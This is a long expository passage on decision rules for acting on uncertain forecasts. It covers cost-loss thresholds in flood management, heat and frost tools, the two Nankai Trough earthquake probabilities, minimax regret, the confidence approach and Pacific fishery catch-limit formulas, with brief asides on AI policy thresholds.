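The Environment Agency manages the risk of flooding from rivers and the sea in England. *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in flood incident management* (Dale, Ji and colleagues, 2013) develops three ways for the agency's flood managers to turn an ensemble forecast into a decision.

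In the basic method, managers choose a threshold by judgement, such as 20, 40 or 60 percent. This suits cheap early steps. For the Colne Barrier, which protects Colchester from tidal floods, Dale and colleagues assumed that one run in 24 above the flood level (4 percent) would be enough for staff to start talking to forecasters and informally checking who was available. Three runs (12.5 percent) would prompt formal checks, though they admit this number was arbitrary. In the forecast on 2 November 2010, 8 of the 24 runs showed flooding six and a half days later, enough for both sets of actions. The threat faded in later forecasts.

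Judgement can also produce thresholds that are hard to defend. The agency's warning teams typically wanted about 70 percent certainty before issuing a flood warning. Under the cost-loss rule, that threshold makes sense only if a warning costs about 70 percent of the loss it prevents. This seems unlikely unless false warnings make people much less willing to respond to later ones.

The simplified method applies the cost-loss rule to the average loss that the action would have avoided in past floods. For the Thames Barrier, Dale and colleagues assumed a cost of £100,000 per closure and counted the benefit to nine riverside areas in west London. The threshold was between 16 and 50 percent, depending mostly on whether homes start to flood when the water is 0.4 metres or 1 metre above the bank. Using their upper estimate of £318,500 per closure, which included a share of the barrier's lifetime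 costs, the lowest threshold would be 51 percent and the highest would exceed 100 percent, at which point no forecast could justify a closure. That result would be strange, because the barrier protects far more of London than those nine areas.

The effectiveness of the action can matter even more. Dale and colleagues estimated that each heavy-rain alert cost £11,000, mostly for the actions its recipients took. The threshold for Doncaster was 9 percent if those actions prevented 10 percent of the flood damage, and 92 percent if they prevented 1 percent. No one had a precise estimate of how much damage the actions prevented.

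The detailed method uses the height of the water in each run as well as the number of runs above the flood level. Managers first estimate the loss $B(h)$ that acting would avoid if the water peaked at height $h$. They then average it over all $n$ runs and act if the average exceeds the cost:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(h_i) > C$$

In an example for the Colne Barrier, 9 of the 24 runs exceeded the flood level of 3.3 metres, all by less than 5 centimetres. The average avoided loss was £101,144, compared with a cost of £4,000 for closing the barrier.

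If every flood did the same damage, the simplified and detailed methods would always agree. They disagree when the floods in the forecast are much worse or much milder than past ones. Suppose the town has 50 runs, its action costs 2 million and the average avoidable loss in past floods was 20 million:

| Forecast | Runs above 4 m | Loss avoided in those runs | Simplified method (threshold 10%) | Detailed method (cost 2 million) |
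|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance of a severe flood | 3 of 50 | 5, 15 and 150 million | 6%: don't act | Average 3.4 million: act |
| Larger chance of a minor flood | 10 of 50 | 5 million each | 20%: act | Average 1 million: don't act |

Damage sometimes jumps like this. At Bewdley, on the River Severn, Dale and colleagues estimated that temporary barriers would prevent £3.2 million of harm at a water level of 5.86 metres and £9.7 million at 6.01 metres. More than half of the increase came from preventing deaths and serious injuries.

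The detailed method is better in principle because it accounts for such jumps. But in the first row of the table, 3 million of the 3.4 million average comes from one run. Without that run, the average would be 0.4 million and the town would do nothing, so the decision depends on the most extreme and least tested part of the forecast.

The Bewdley test shows only that the arithmetic works. The real forecasts were poor for 11 of the 12 high-water events, so the consultants took the best one and adjusted its timing and levels to match those observed. Dale and colleagues present all three methods as illustrations. They let managers overrule the result if they record the reason, for example that a festival has brought more people to the flood plain.

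Adoption of ensemble forecasts has been slow for river floods, though they were in use for coastal floods by 2020. Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues (2020) interviewed six of the agency's duty officers in 2018 for *Are we talking just a bit of water out of bank?*. The officers worked with two river scenarios, a "best estimate" and a "reasonable worst case", but made largely yes-or-no decisions. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Strategic plan 2025 to 2027* (2026) still lists a successful trial of ensemble flood forecasting among its aims.

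### Heat at the Olympics and frost in vineyards

Météo-France built two prototype tools that combine probability and severity more simply than the detailed method. Each uses a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other. A small chance of a severe event can get the same colour as a large chance of a milder one.

The first tool was for heat at the Paris 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. It measures heat stress by the wet-bulb globe temperature, which combines humidity, radiant heat and air temperature:

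$$\text{WBGT} = 0.7\,T_{\text{wet bulb}} + 0.2\,T_{\text{globe}} + 0.1\,T_{\text{air}}$$

The probability bands start at 11, 23 and 52 percent, or about 6, 12 and 27 of ECMWF's 51 runs. The severity scale came from discussions with the organisers and sports forecasters. The tool has three levels of risk (none, caution and alert) but no explicit costs or losses. An alert could mean rescheduling an event, but the organisers were free to decide, because the cost of a false alarm differs between a marathon and an indoor match.

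Ponzano and colleagues tested the tool on 12 August 2024, the hottest day of the year in Paris and the day after the Olympics closed. One station reached 29.5°C on the WBGT scale, above the alert level of 28. The tool had shown the right level of risk from five days ahead. The ordinary single-run forecast was too low until the day before, and the forecasters' own bulletins also started too low. The forecasters had access to the tool but weren't yet used to it, so they relied mainly on their usual models. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single day chosen because it was hot, so it doesn't show how often the tool would have raised an alert on days that turned out to be mild.

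The second tool, for spring frost in the Médoc vineyards near Bordeaux, does use costs and losses. Ponzano and colleagues assumed that a hectare of vines brings in €50,000 a year and loses 5 percent of that at 1°C, 10 percent at 0°C and 30 percent at −2°C. Sprinklers to protect the vines cost €350 a hectare to run, plus the €14,000 purchase price spread over 20 years. If we count only the running cost and assume that the sprinklers prevent all the damage, the cost-loss thresholds would be 14, 7 and about 2 percent.

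Because the forecasts are biased, the tool tests different thresholds on past forecasts and keeps the one that would have saved the most money, rather than using these plain ratios. This method comes from Mylne's *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* (2002). The tool selects lower thresholds for more severe frosts. It also sets a separate threshold for each lead time, since forecasts four days ahead are less accurate than those for the next night.

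Ponzano and colleagues then calculated what growers would have spent at 20 weather stations over five springs, from 2019 to 2023, treating each station as a vineyard. Never protecting the vines was the most expensive strategy. Following a single-run forecast cost less, following the ensemble with the selected threshold cost even less, and a perfect forecast would have cost the least. However, the thresholds seem to have been chosen using the same five springs as the savings calculation, which would overstate what a grower could expect to save in a new year. The savings also take years to appear, because damaging frosts are rare.

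### When the stated probability is wrong

The cost-loss rule assumes that the forecast probabilities are calibrated. When they are not, Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) give a more general rule, which is to act when the event's observed frequency at the stated probability exceeds the cost-loss ratio. Mylne's method achieves a similar result without recalibrating the forecasts, because a threshold that saved money in the past already accounts for their bias.

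Both corrections need a record of past forecasts and outcomes. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, cautions that a threshold selected on past performance may be less useful for new forecasts, either because the sample was too small or because conditions have changed. Forecasts of a new AI capability have no such record, so officials would be comparing $C/L$ with a probability that no one has been able to check. If several models give different probabilities, officials would also have to decide which one to use.

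### Losses without a price and costs to other people

The rule needs the cost and the loss in the same units, but these don't have to be money. Dale and colleagues give the example of an evacuation that puts lives at risk. If evacuating a hospital would cause one death on average and prevent 20 if a flood came, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent.

When the cost is in money but part of the loss is not, setting a threshold means putting a price on that part. Suppose the town's early action would also save two lives in a flood. Valuing each life at 2 million raises the avoidable loss from 20 million to 24 million and lowers the threshold to 8.3 percent. At 10 million a life, the threshold falls to 5 percent. Any threshold officials pick implies a price, even if they refuse to choose one. Acting at 1 percent implies an avoidable loss of 200 million. Subtracting the original 20 million leaves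 180 million, or 90 million for each life.

The rule also adds up everyone's costs and losses as if they belonged to one person. This works for a grower who pays for the sprinklers and owns the grapes. But *Probabilistic forecasting and the reshaping of flood risk management* (Michaels, 2015) points out that flood managers make yes-or-no decisions on behalf of other people, and the same flood costs those people different amounts. Suppose 1.5 million of the town's 2 million cost of acting is lost trade for shops on high ground, and households on the flood plain pay the rest. The households would want to act at 2.5 percent, while the shopkeepers would gain nothing from acting at any probability. The 10 percent threshold is right only for someone who gives both groups equal weight, and it doesn't settle whether the households should compensate the shops.

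Michaels notes that whoever judges an uncertain forecast also gets the blame. An official who expects more blame for a miss than for ten false alarms will want a lower threshold than the town's costs justify. Dale and colleagues suggest asking communities at what probability they would like a warning. That helps when the people who receive the warning also bear most of its cost. It would be harder to set the threshold for an AI licensing rule this way, because developers and their customers would bear much of the cost of a rule that would protect everyone.

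### Irreversible and unbounded losses

Acting at $C/L$ gives the lowest average expense over many decisions. Richardson lists the assumption that users care only about this average as one of the model's limits. A town that one bad flood could bankrupt has reason to pay more on average to avoid that loss.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculated how much difference this makes. In the example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 on average and the cost-loss ratio is 1/10. To minimise the average loss over 30 days, the user should accept unnecessary warnings on 8 percent of the days without the hazard. To minimise a bad-case total, one that losses would rarely exceed, the user should accept them on 23 percent. Stephenson's formulas imply that this change raises the share of hazards caught from just under half to about three quarters.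 The average expense over 30 days also rises, from 0.81 to 0.99 times the loss from one unprotected event, compared with 1.0 for never acting. A user who minimises the bad-case total therefore gives up nearly all the average saving to have fewer months with very high losses.

A permanent loss may leave no later decisions to average over. If the loss is also enormous, the ratio of cost to loss stops being useful. Suppose an action costs 1 billion dollars and would certainly prevent human extinction if it were otherwise going to happen. If the 8 billion people alive are valued at only 1 million dollars each, the threshold is about 1 in 8 million. Counting the people who would have been born later lowers it further, with no obvious limit.

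No forecast can resolve a probability as small as this threshold. Under the standard correction for small ensembles, an event that appears in none of 51 runs still gets a probability of 1.9 percent, about 150,000 times the threshold. The trigger would fire on every forecast, so the forecast would no longer affect the decision. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough imagined loss justifies almost any sacrifice on almost no evidence.

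Stephenson's analysis avoids this by assuming that losses have a finite upper limit, which is reasonable for storms and keeps $C/L$ from falling to zero. In that model, forecasts become less accurate as events become rarer, so a forecasting system can beat a policy of never acting only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur. If losses had no upper limit, the best policy would instead be to act all the time.

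Low effectiveness can reverse the result again. The threshold of 1 in 8 million applies only if the action is certain to work. If the action had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the extinction, the avoidable loss would be 8 billion dollars and the threshold would be 12.5 percent. At one in ten million, the threshold would exceed 100 percent and no forecast could justify acting. No one can measure the effectiveness $e$ that accurately for an event that has never happened. The action may also increase the risk in some other way, in which case its cost includes a share of the same loss. Whether to act then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities.

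In practice, people limit the loss before they calculate the ratio. The damage tool that Dale and colleagues adapted caps the score for each type of harm, and they describe the cut-off as subjective. A government could do the same for extinction by setting a maximum loss, or it could decide how much it is willing to spend and at what probability. Either choice would give a usable threshold, but the threshold would come from that choice, and dividing $C$ by $L$ would not justify it.

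## Choosing a rule when the models disagree

The cost-loss rule needs a single probability to compare with the threshold. In September 2025, a Japanese government committee published two probabilities for the same earthquake, one roughly twice as high as the other.

### Two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough lies off Japan's Pacific coast, where one tectonic plate slides under another. At least nine earthquakes of about magnitude 8 to 9 have struck along it since 684, usually 100 to 150 years apart and most recently in 1946. The government estimates that the worst case would kill about 298,000 people. Every January the Earthquake Research Committee recalculates the chance of another such earthquake within 30 years, and by January 2025 its figure had reached about 80 percent. On 26 September that year, the committee replaced that figure with "about 60 to 90 percent or more"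 and listed "20 to 50 percent" beside it.

Both new figures answer the same question. Let $F(t)$ be the share of intervals between earthquakes that last $t$ years or less. If $T$ years have passed since the last earthquake, the chance of another in the next 30 is

$$p = \frac{F(T+30)-F(T)}{1-F(T)}$$

$T$ is about 78 years, so the answer depends on how long the intervals usually last, and the two models estimate this differently.

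The lower figure comes from the Brownian passage time model, in which strain builds up unevenly between the plates until they slip. The committee fits this model using only the dates of past earthquakes, as it does for other offshore earthquakes around Japan.

The higher figure also uses the committee's estimates of how far the ground rose at Murotsu harbour, in Kochi Prefecture, during the earthquakes of 1707, 1854 and 1946. A larger rise suggests that the plates slipped further and released more strain, so the next earthquake should take longer to come. The rises in 1707 and 1854 were roughly proportional to the waits that followed, but those are the only two complete waits, which is very little evidence for a rule. The rule gives a shorter wait after 1946 than the dates alone do, and therefore a higher probability.

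Critics complained that the committee was ignoring errors in the old harbour measurements and that a special model used only for the Nankai Trough was inflating the risk, according to Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025). The committee responded by merging the harbour rule with the dates-only model and allowing for the measurement errors, which widened "about 80 percent" to "60 to 90 percent or more". Jiji Press's *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gives the top of that range as 94.5 percent or higher. A committee draft from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (2025) shows that both ranges are 70 percent intervals, so even if one of the models is correct, there is a 30 percent chance that the right figure lies outside its range.

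A lower figure had also appeared in the 2013 evaluation, which gave 60 to 70 percent in its main text and 10 to 30 percent, from the dates-only model, in the explanatory notes. After that, the committee updated only the higher figure. According to the official briefing on the change, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), the committee had kept the harbour model because the previous edition used it, not because it had found the model better.

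In 2025 the committee again concluded that it could not say which model was scientifically better. It put both results in Rank III, the highest of its three danger ranks, which covers probabilities of 26 percent or more. The lower range starts at only 20 percent, so the rank presumably depends on a more central value. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion recommends that local officials tell residents the rank. If officials need a number, it recommends that they stress the higher one, on the principle "when in doubt, act". Science Japan warns against merging the two ranges into "20 to 90 percent".

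Local officials disliked having two numbers. Tokyo Weekender reported that Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called them "extremely confusing", and that Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared the wider range would make people less careful about preparing. An official in Kochi Prefecture expected to focus on the higher figure.

The disagreement matters only for some decisions. A town that would build an evacuation tower at any chance above 10 percent can build it without choosing a model. If a measure is worth its cost only above 50 percent, it is justified under the harbour model but not the dates-only model. The town then needs a rule for choosing between them.

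### Averages, medians and worst cases

Suppose the river town's three flood models give a 2, a 10 and a 40 percent chance that the river will pass 4 metres. Acting costs 3 million and would prevent a loss of 20 million, so the cost-loss threshold is 15 percent. The town would act if it used the average of the three probabilities (17 percent) or the highest (40 percent), but not if it used the median (10 percent).

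The argument for using the average is that it equals the town's own probability of a flood if the town thinks each model is equally likely to be right. At that probability, not acting costs 3.5 million on average, compared with 3 million for acting. The median lacks this justification because it doesn't depend on how far the highest forecast is from the others. It would still be 10 percent if the highest forecast were 99 percent, and a town using it would disregard a one-in-three chance that a flood was almost certain.

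But an average hides the disagreement, as it did for the town's models A and B. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) object that averaging throws away useful information. They argue that when a lot is at stake, a decision can reasonably depend on how well scientists understand the problem as well as on their central estimate.

Weighting models by their past performance requires a record to score them on, and the record may be short. The standard database of Atlantic hurricanes that have hit the United States has about 300 storms, about a third of them major. British regulators require insurers to hold enough capital that they would fail no more than once in 200 years, but at most 120 years of the hurricane data are usable. The weights also depend on the scoring method. Roussos and colleagues point to an Australian website covering more than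 fifty ways of checking forecasts, and argue that choosing among them raises the same difficulty as choosing among models.

Climate scientists have often defended averaging on the grounds that the average matches past climate better than the individual models do on average. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, replies that this may be a result of algebra rather than a discovery about climate models. For forecasts $p_i$ with average $\bar{p}$, and a true value $q$,

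$$(\bar{p}-q)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-q)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the squared error of the average can't exceed the average squared error of the models. If the town's true chance of a flood is 2 percent, the average forecast of about 17 percent has a squared error of 235 squared percentage points, while the three models' squared errors average 503. But the 2 percent model is exactly right, and the 10 percent model is also closer to the truth than the average is.

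Roussos and colleagues still accept averaging where the uncertainty is small, there are enough data to score the models, and different scoring methods give similar results. A town that forecasts the same river every week may meet those conditions, but they are much harder to meet for an earthquake that comes once a century.

A town that doesn't trust any weights can use the worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin. The town finds each action's worst average result under any of the models, then chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. Acting costs 3 million under every model, while not acting costs an average of up to 8 million (40 percent of 20 million), so the town acts. When the cost of acting is fixed, the town only has to compare the highest probability with the threshold. The Japanese committee's advice to stress the higher figure follows the same logic.

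Under this rule, one extreme model can determine the outcome. If a hundred models gave 2 percent and one gave 16, the town would act. Anyone who wanted the town to act would only need to get one such model onto the list. In insurance, a higher probability means a higher price, and *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) finds that counting every plausible model would often push premiums and capital reserves beyond what is commercially viable.

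One way to soften the rule is to average the highest and lowest figures, with a weight that expresses how pessimistic the town wants to be. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the highest, the town acts if

$$\alpha \times 40\% + (1-\alpha)\times 2\% > 15\%$$

which is true for any $\alpha$ above 0.34. The town still has to choose the weight, and the two extreme models still determine the result.

A worst-case rule doesn't always favour action either. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that maximin chooses an existing treatment over a new one of uncertain benefit, regardless of the data. Maximin can also stop the town from acting if the doubt is about whether its own measures work. Suppose everyone agrees on a 40 percent chance of a flood, but one engineer thinks that acting would prevent the whole loss of 20 million and another thinks it would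 prevent none of it. Not acting costs 8 million on average. Acting costs 3 million if it works and an average of 11 million if it doesn't, so under maximin the town does nothing.

### Minimax regret

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has long argued for minimax regret, a rule that counts errors in both directions. An action's regret under a given model is how much worse it would turn out than the best available action if that model were right. The town finds each action's largest regret across the models and picks the action for which this is smallest.

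Regret in this sense has nothing to do with whether a flood then comes. If the 2 percent model is right, doing nothing was the best choice and has no regret, even if the river floods the next day. For the three flood models, in millions:

| | If 2% is right | If 10% is right | If 40% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| Average cost of not acting | 0.4 | 2 | 8 | |
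| Regret of acting | 2.6 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Regret of not acting | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The largest regret is smaller for acting, so the town acts.

For a yes-or-no choice, the calculation reduces to a comparison of two numbers. Let $L$ be the avoidable loss and $t$ the cost-loss threshold, so that acting costs $tL$. Suppose the models' probabilities run from $p_{\min}$, below the threshold, to $p_{\max}$, above it. Acting is a mistake if the true probability $p$ is below $t$. It then costs $tL$ when doing nothing would have cost $pL$, so the regret is $(t-p)L$, which is largest at $p_{\min}$. Not acting is a mistake if $p$ is above $t$, and its regret, $(p-t)L$, is largest at $p_{\max}$. Acting therefore has the smaller maximum regret when

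$$t-p_{\min} < p_{\max}-t, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p_{\min}+p_{\max}}{2} > t$$

The town compares the midpoint of the range with the threshold. The midpoint of 2 and 40 percent is 21 percent, which is above the 15 percent threshold. Dominitz and Manski (2026) derive the same result in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, and who knows only a range for the chance of illness.

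The midpoint rule is more moderate than the worst-case rule, because the highest model has to exceed the threshold by more than the lowest model falls short of it. With the lowest model at 2 percent, the town acts only if the highest is above 28 percent. The rule also differs from maximin in the example of the two engineers. The town acts, because the regret from acting if the measures are useless is 3 million, while the regret from not acting if they work is 5 million.

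If the action can be divided, minimax regret usually means taking only part of it. Suppose the town can protect any share $f$ of the flood plain, with costs and benefits in proportion. Its regret is $2.6f$ million if the 2 percent model is right and $5(1-f)$ million if the 40 percent model is right. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, which happens when the town protects 66 percent of the flood plain, and the largest regret then falls to 1.7 million. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Partial protection suits sandbags better than an evacuation order, and the town would have to explain to a third of its households why it had left them out.

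DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the method to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Their planner was unsure which of six climate models was right and which of seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, to use. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future costs count for less than present ones. For each of the 42 combinations of model and rate, they calculated the cheapest path of emission cuts, counting both the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. They then added a policy of doing nothing and calculated the regret of all 43 policies under every combination.

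The result favoured a low discount rate of 2 percent and kept warming below 2°C above the 1900–10 level for most of the weights tried on costs and damages. People disagree about discount rates partly for moral reasons, because they give different weight to later generations, and the planner did not have to settle that argument first. However, every policy on the list except doing nothing was the best one for some combination. A compromise path that was not the best for any combination might have had a lower maximum regret.

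Officials can also adjust the threshold. The 15 percent figure is right for a model that gives correct probabilities, but Dominitz and Manski (2025) show in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* that it can be wrong for a faulty one. They recommend choosing the model and the threshold together. In their calculations, a planner predicted an event in a population divided into four groups. Adjusting the threshold helped most when the planner knew that the risk never fell from one group to the next. With suitable thresholds, faulty models then often did almost as well as a correct one. When the risk could vary among the groups in any way, faulty models led to large regrets.

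### Which models to admit

Minimax regret uses only the two ends of the range, so the decision depends on which models the town includes. The table shows how changing the town's list of models affects each rule's result, with a threshold of 15 percent throughout.

| Models | Average | Median | Highest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 10, 40 | 17: act | 10: don't | 40: act | 21: act |
| 2, 10, 10, 10, 40 | 14: don't | 10: don't | 40: act | 21: act |
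| 2, 10, 27 | 13: don't | 10: don't | 27: act | 14.5: don't |
| 2, 10 | 6: don't | 6: don't | 10: don't | 6: don't |
| 2, 10, 40, 90 | 36: act | 25: act | 90: act | 46: act |

Adding two copies of the 10 percent model provides no new information about the river, but it moves the average below the threshold. The highest figure and the midpoint don't change, which is an advantage when modelling groups borrow from each other, as climate modellers do. However, removing the 40 percent model reverses the result under the midpoint and worst-case rules. Every rule in the table, including averaging, depends in some way on which models are admitted.

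A regulator could admit only models that pass a test, such as a minimum level of reliability or a maximum distance from the best model, but Bradley warns that such a test can itself be arbitrary. The climate study had the same weakness, and Dominitz and Manski say that nothing justifies assuming that one of its six models is correct.

They propose to admit models by degrees. Each model $s$ gets a degree of membership $\mu_s$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its regret. The town acts if

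$$\max_{p_s>t}\ \mu_s(p_s-t) \;>\; \max_{p_s<t}\ \mu_s(t-p_s)$$

If all three flood models have full membership, the comparison is 25 percentage points against 13, and the town acts. If the town gives the 40 percent model a membership of 0.5, the comparison is 12.5 against 13, and the town doesn't act. Unlike probabilities, memberships need not add up to 1, so the town can lower one model's membership without raising the others'.

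The town can also give some membership to the possibility that every model on the list is wrong, but it then has to set limits on how bad things could be in that case. If it knows only that the true chance is between 0 and 100 percent, not acting could be wrong by as much as 85 points and acting by as much as 15. With the 40 percent model still at half membership, any membership above 0.15 for "none of these" switches the decision back to acting. The decision can therefore depend on how much membership the town gives to a possibility nobody has modelled. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find this number hard to give, and they plan to study whether decision-makers find degrees of membership useful at all.

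Manski concedes that when no action is best under every model, nobody can show that a particular choice is optimal, only that it is reasonable. Someone who picks a single model can claim that their policy is optimal, but the claim is only as good as their reason for picking that model.

### The confidence approach

The rules above take a set of models as given. The confidence approach, developed by Brian Hill and later by the philosopher Richard Bradley, uses a larger set when more is at stake. Officials following it might accept the best model's figure for a small decision but consider the range of figures from more models for a large one.

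Nobody can be more confident in a precise claim than in a vaguer one that includes it. A forecaster may have little confidence that the chance of a flood is exactly 10 percent, more that it is between 2 and 10 percent, and still more that it is between 2 and 40 percent. A decision-maker can group these nested ranges into levels, such as low, medium and high confidence, and decide in advance which level to require for each degree of stakes. The decision-maker then applies a rule such as maximin or minimax regret to the narrowest range at the required level.

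Roussos and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that wants to sell one policy, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. They imitate a commercial collection of 13 hurricane models, but use ten invented ones, with probabilities from 0.61 to 0.92 percent. The insurer has to hold $100,000 in reserve, which costs 5 percent a year, so the lowest price that covers its costs is

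$$\$5{,}000 + p \times \$100{,}000$$

The insurer builds its sets by starting with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.70 percent, and adding the others in order. It first assigns low confidence to sets of up to four models, medium to sets of five to seven, and high to sets of eight to ten. The eighth model, the last in the narrowest high-confidence set, was built for a different region, and its makers doubt it. The insurer therefore moves the eight-model set down to medium.

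The policy would be the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so the insurer rates the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its own rules call for medium confidence when the stakes are between 0.6 and 0.9. The narrowest medium-confidence set contains five models, whose estimates range from 0.68 to 0.76 percent. Under maximin, the insurer uses the highest estimate, 0.76 percent.

| Method | Probability | Price of a single policy | Price of each of 20 policies |
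|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 | $970 |
| Confidence approach, medium | 0.76% | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| Confidence approach, high | 0.91% | $5,910 | $1,160 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 | $1,690 |

The last column shows prices when 20 policies share the same reserve. The medium-confidence price is then 4 percent above the average-based price and 40 percent below the "safety" price. The table includes the safety price because underwriters told Roussos and colleagues that they sometimes inflate an average they don't trust, for instance by doubling it. The confidence approach would let the insurer sell many more policies than inflating the average would.

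The method can have a larger effect than the example suggests, because the ten models in the example nearly agree and the town's models do not. If the town trusts the 10 percent model most and adds the others by distance, its sets are 10 percent alone at low confidence, 2 to 10 percent at medium confidence, and 2 to 40 percent at high confidence. With maximin, it acts only at high confidence, because only that set includes a figure above the 15 percent threshold. If the cost and the loss both became a thousand times larger, the confidence approach could lead to a different decision, but the cost-loss rule would not, because its threshold would still be 15 percent.

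Much of this depends on judgement, because someone has to rate the stakes, decide how much confidence they call for and draw the lines between confidence levels. Moving the eight-model set from high to medium confidence raised the price a high-stakes insurer would charge from $5,860 to $5,910. The reason was sound, but an official who disliked a result could move a line in the same way. To prevent this with a forecast trigger, officials would have to fix the levels and the stakes before the forecasts came in.

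Roussos and colleagues reply that the other methods also involve judgement, but decision-makers can't easily see it. Averaging requires a choice of scoring method, which few decision-makers can assess, and managers far removed from the modelling often set the safety factor. With the confidence approach, decision-makers answer questions they are able to judge, and they can apply the same answers to later decisions. Bradley adds that the approach divides the work sensibly, with scientists ranking the sets by the quantity and quality of the evidence and the people responsible for the decision choosing how much confidence they need.

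If scientists can rank all the models, Roussos and colleagues would start with the best and add the others in order of rank. If only the best model can be identified, they would add the others in order of their distance from it. If there is no best model, they would sometimes start from the average and use statistical methods to widen the range around it. In the worst case, nobody trusts any ranking or average, and only the full range of the models remains. Even that range deserves only low confidence because all the models may omit something, so a high-stakes decision calls for a wider range, which at the extreme runs from 0 to 100 percent.

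A range from 0 to 100 percent makes the forecast irrelevant. Under maximin, the town would act whenever acting cost less than the avoidable loss. Under minimax regret, it would use the midpoint, 50 percent, and act whenever acting cost less than half the avoidable loss. Complete ignorance would then set off every trigger with a threshold below 50 percent, whereas poor satellite data kept the collision probability too low to trigger an alarm. Forecasts of when AI will first reach a given capability have no track record, so their range could be nearly this wide.

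## Writing caution into the rule, and how far the law allows it

Under two American conservation laws, regulators use formulas that tighten a limit step by step as the spread grows. When they write the formula, they decide how cautious to be, and the spread then determines the size of the safety margin.

### Catch limits on the Pacific coast

The Pacific Fishery Management Council recommends how much fish boats may catch in federal waters off Washington, Oregon and California, and the National Marine Fisheries Service approves the limits. For each stock, scientists first estimate the overfishing level, the yearly catch above which fishing would be unsustainable. Because the estimate could be too high, they set the limit below it:

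$$\text{limit} = \text{overfishing level} \times e^{\sigma z}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the estimate is. The council chooses what chance of overfishing to accept, and $z$ is the point on the standard normal distribution with that chance below it. At 45 percent $z$ is −0.126, and at 40 percent it is −0.253.

The formula treats the logarithm of the true overfishing level as normally distributed, with the scientists' estimate as the median and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation. A limit allows overfishing if the true level is lower than the limit, and the chance of that is

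$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(\text{limit}) - \ln(\text{overfishing level})}{\sigma}\right)$$

Setting this equal to the accepted chance and solving for the limit gives the formula. The table shows the limit as a share of the estimated overfishing level.

| Data on the stock | σ | 45% chance accepted | 40% chance accepted | 49.9% chance accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 93.9% | 88.1% | 99.9% |
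| Moderate | 1 | 88.2% | 77.6% | 99.7% |
| Poor | 2 | 77.8% | 60.2% | 99.5% |

The columns for 45 and 40 percent match the reductions in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019). The committee obtained the value of 0.5 mainly by measuring how much successive assessments of the same stocks disagreed. It then used its judgement to double that value for stocks with moderate data and quadruple it for stocks with poor data. Measuring disagreement misses mistakes that all the assessments share, so $\sigma$ can be too small, as the spread between climate models can be for the same reason.

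The margin also grows as an assessment gets older. For the first two groups, $\sigma$ rises by 7.5 percent of its starting value each year and returns to that value when scientists reassess the stock. With good data and a 45 percent chance, the reduction grows from 6.1 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth.

These settings were still in use in 2026. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) gives 45 percent as the highest chance the council may accept, and its figures for 2025 fit the formula. Scientists assessed petrale sole in 2023, so by 2025 its $\sigma$ had grown to 0.5375. The formula turns an overfishing level of 2,518 tonnes into the published limit of 2,354. Pacific cod had an overfishing level of 3,200 tonnes and a limit of 1,926, as expected with poor data and a 40 percent chance. For sardines in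 2026–27, the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026) reports an overfishing level of 4,645 tonnes and, with $\sigma$ at 2 and a 45 percent chance, a limit of 3,613. The council then capped the catch lower still, at 2,200 tonnes.

With this catch formula, a wider spread always lowers the limit as long as the accepted chance is below 50 percent, because the formula fixes the probability and adjusts the permitted catch to match. A satellite operator's collision alarm instead compares the probability of an event with a fixed threshold, so it can stop sounding when the data get worse.

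However, fixing the chance of overfishing doesn't control how severe the overfishing could be. When $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the accepted chance is 45 percent, there is about a 7 percent chance that the limit is more than twice the true overfishing level. When $\sigma$ is 2, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of seven, so even the larger cut of 22 percent leaves that chance at 32 percent.

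The formula also responds less and less to the spread as the accepted chance approaches 50 percent, because $z$ approaches zero. In a report written with the fisheries service, the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) examined raising the cap from 45 to 49.9 percent. At that cap, a stock with poor data would lose only half a percent (last column of the table). The North Pacific council already allows 49 percent, while several other councils choose 40 percent or lower.

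### Limits on marine mammal deaths

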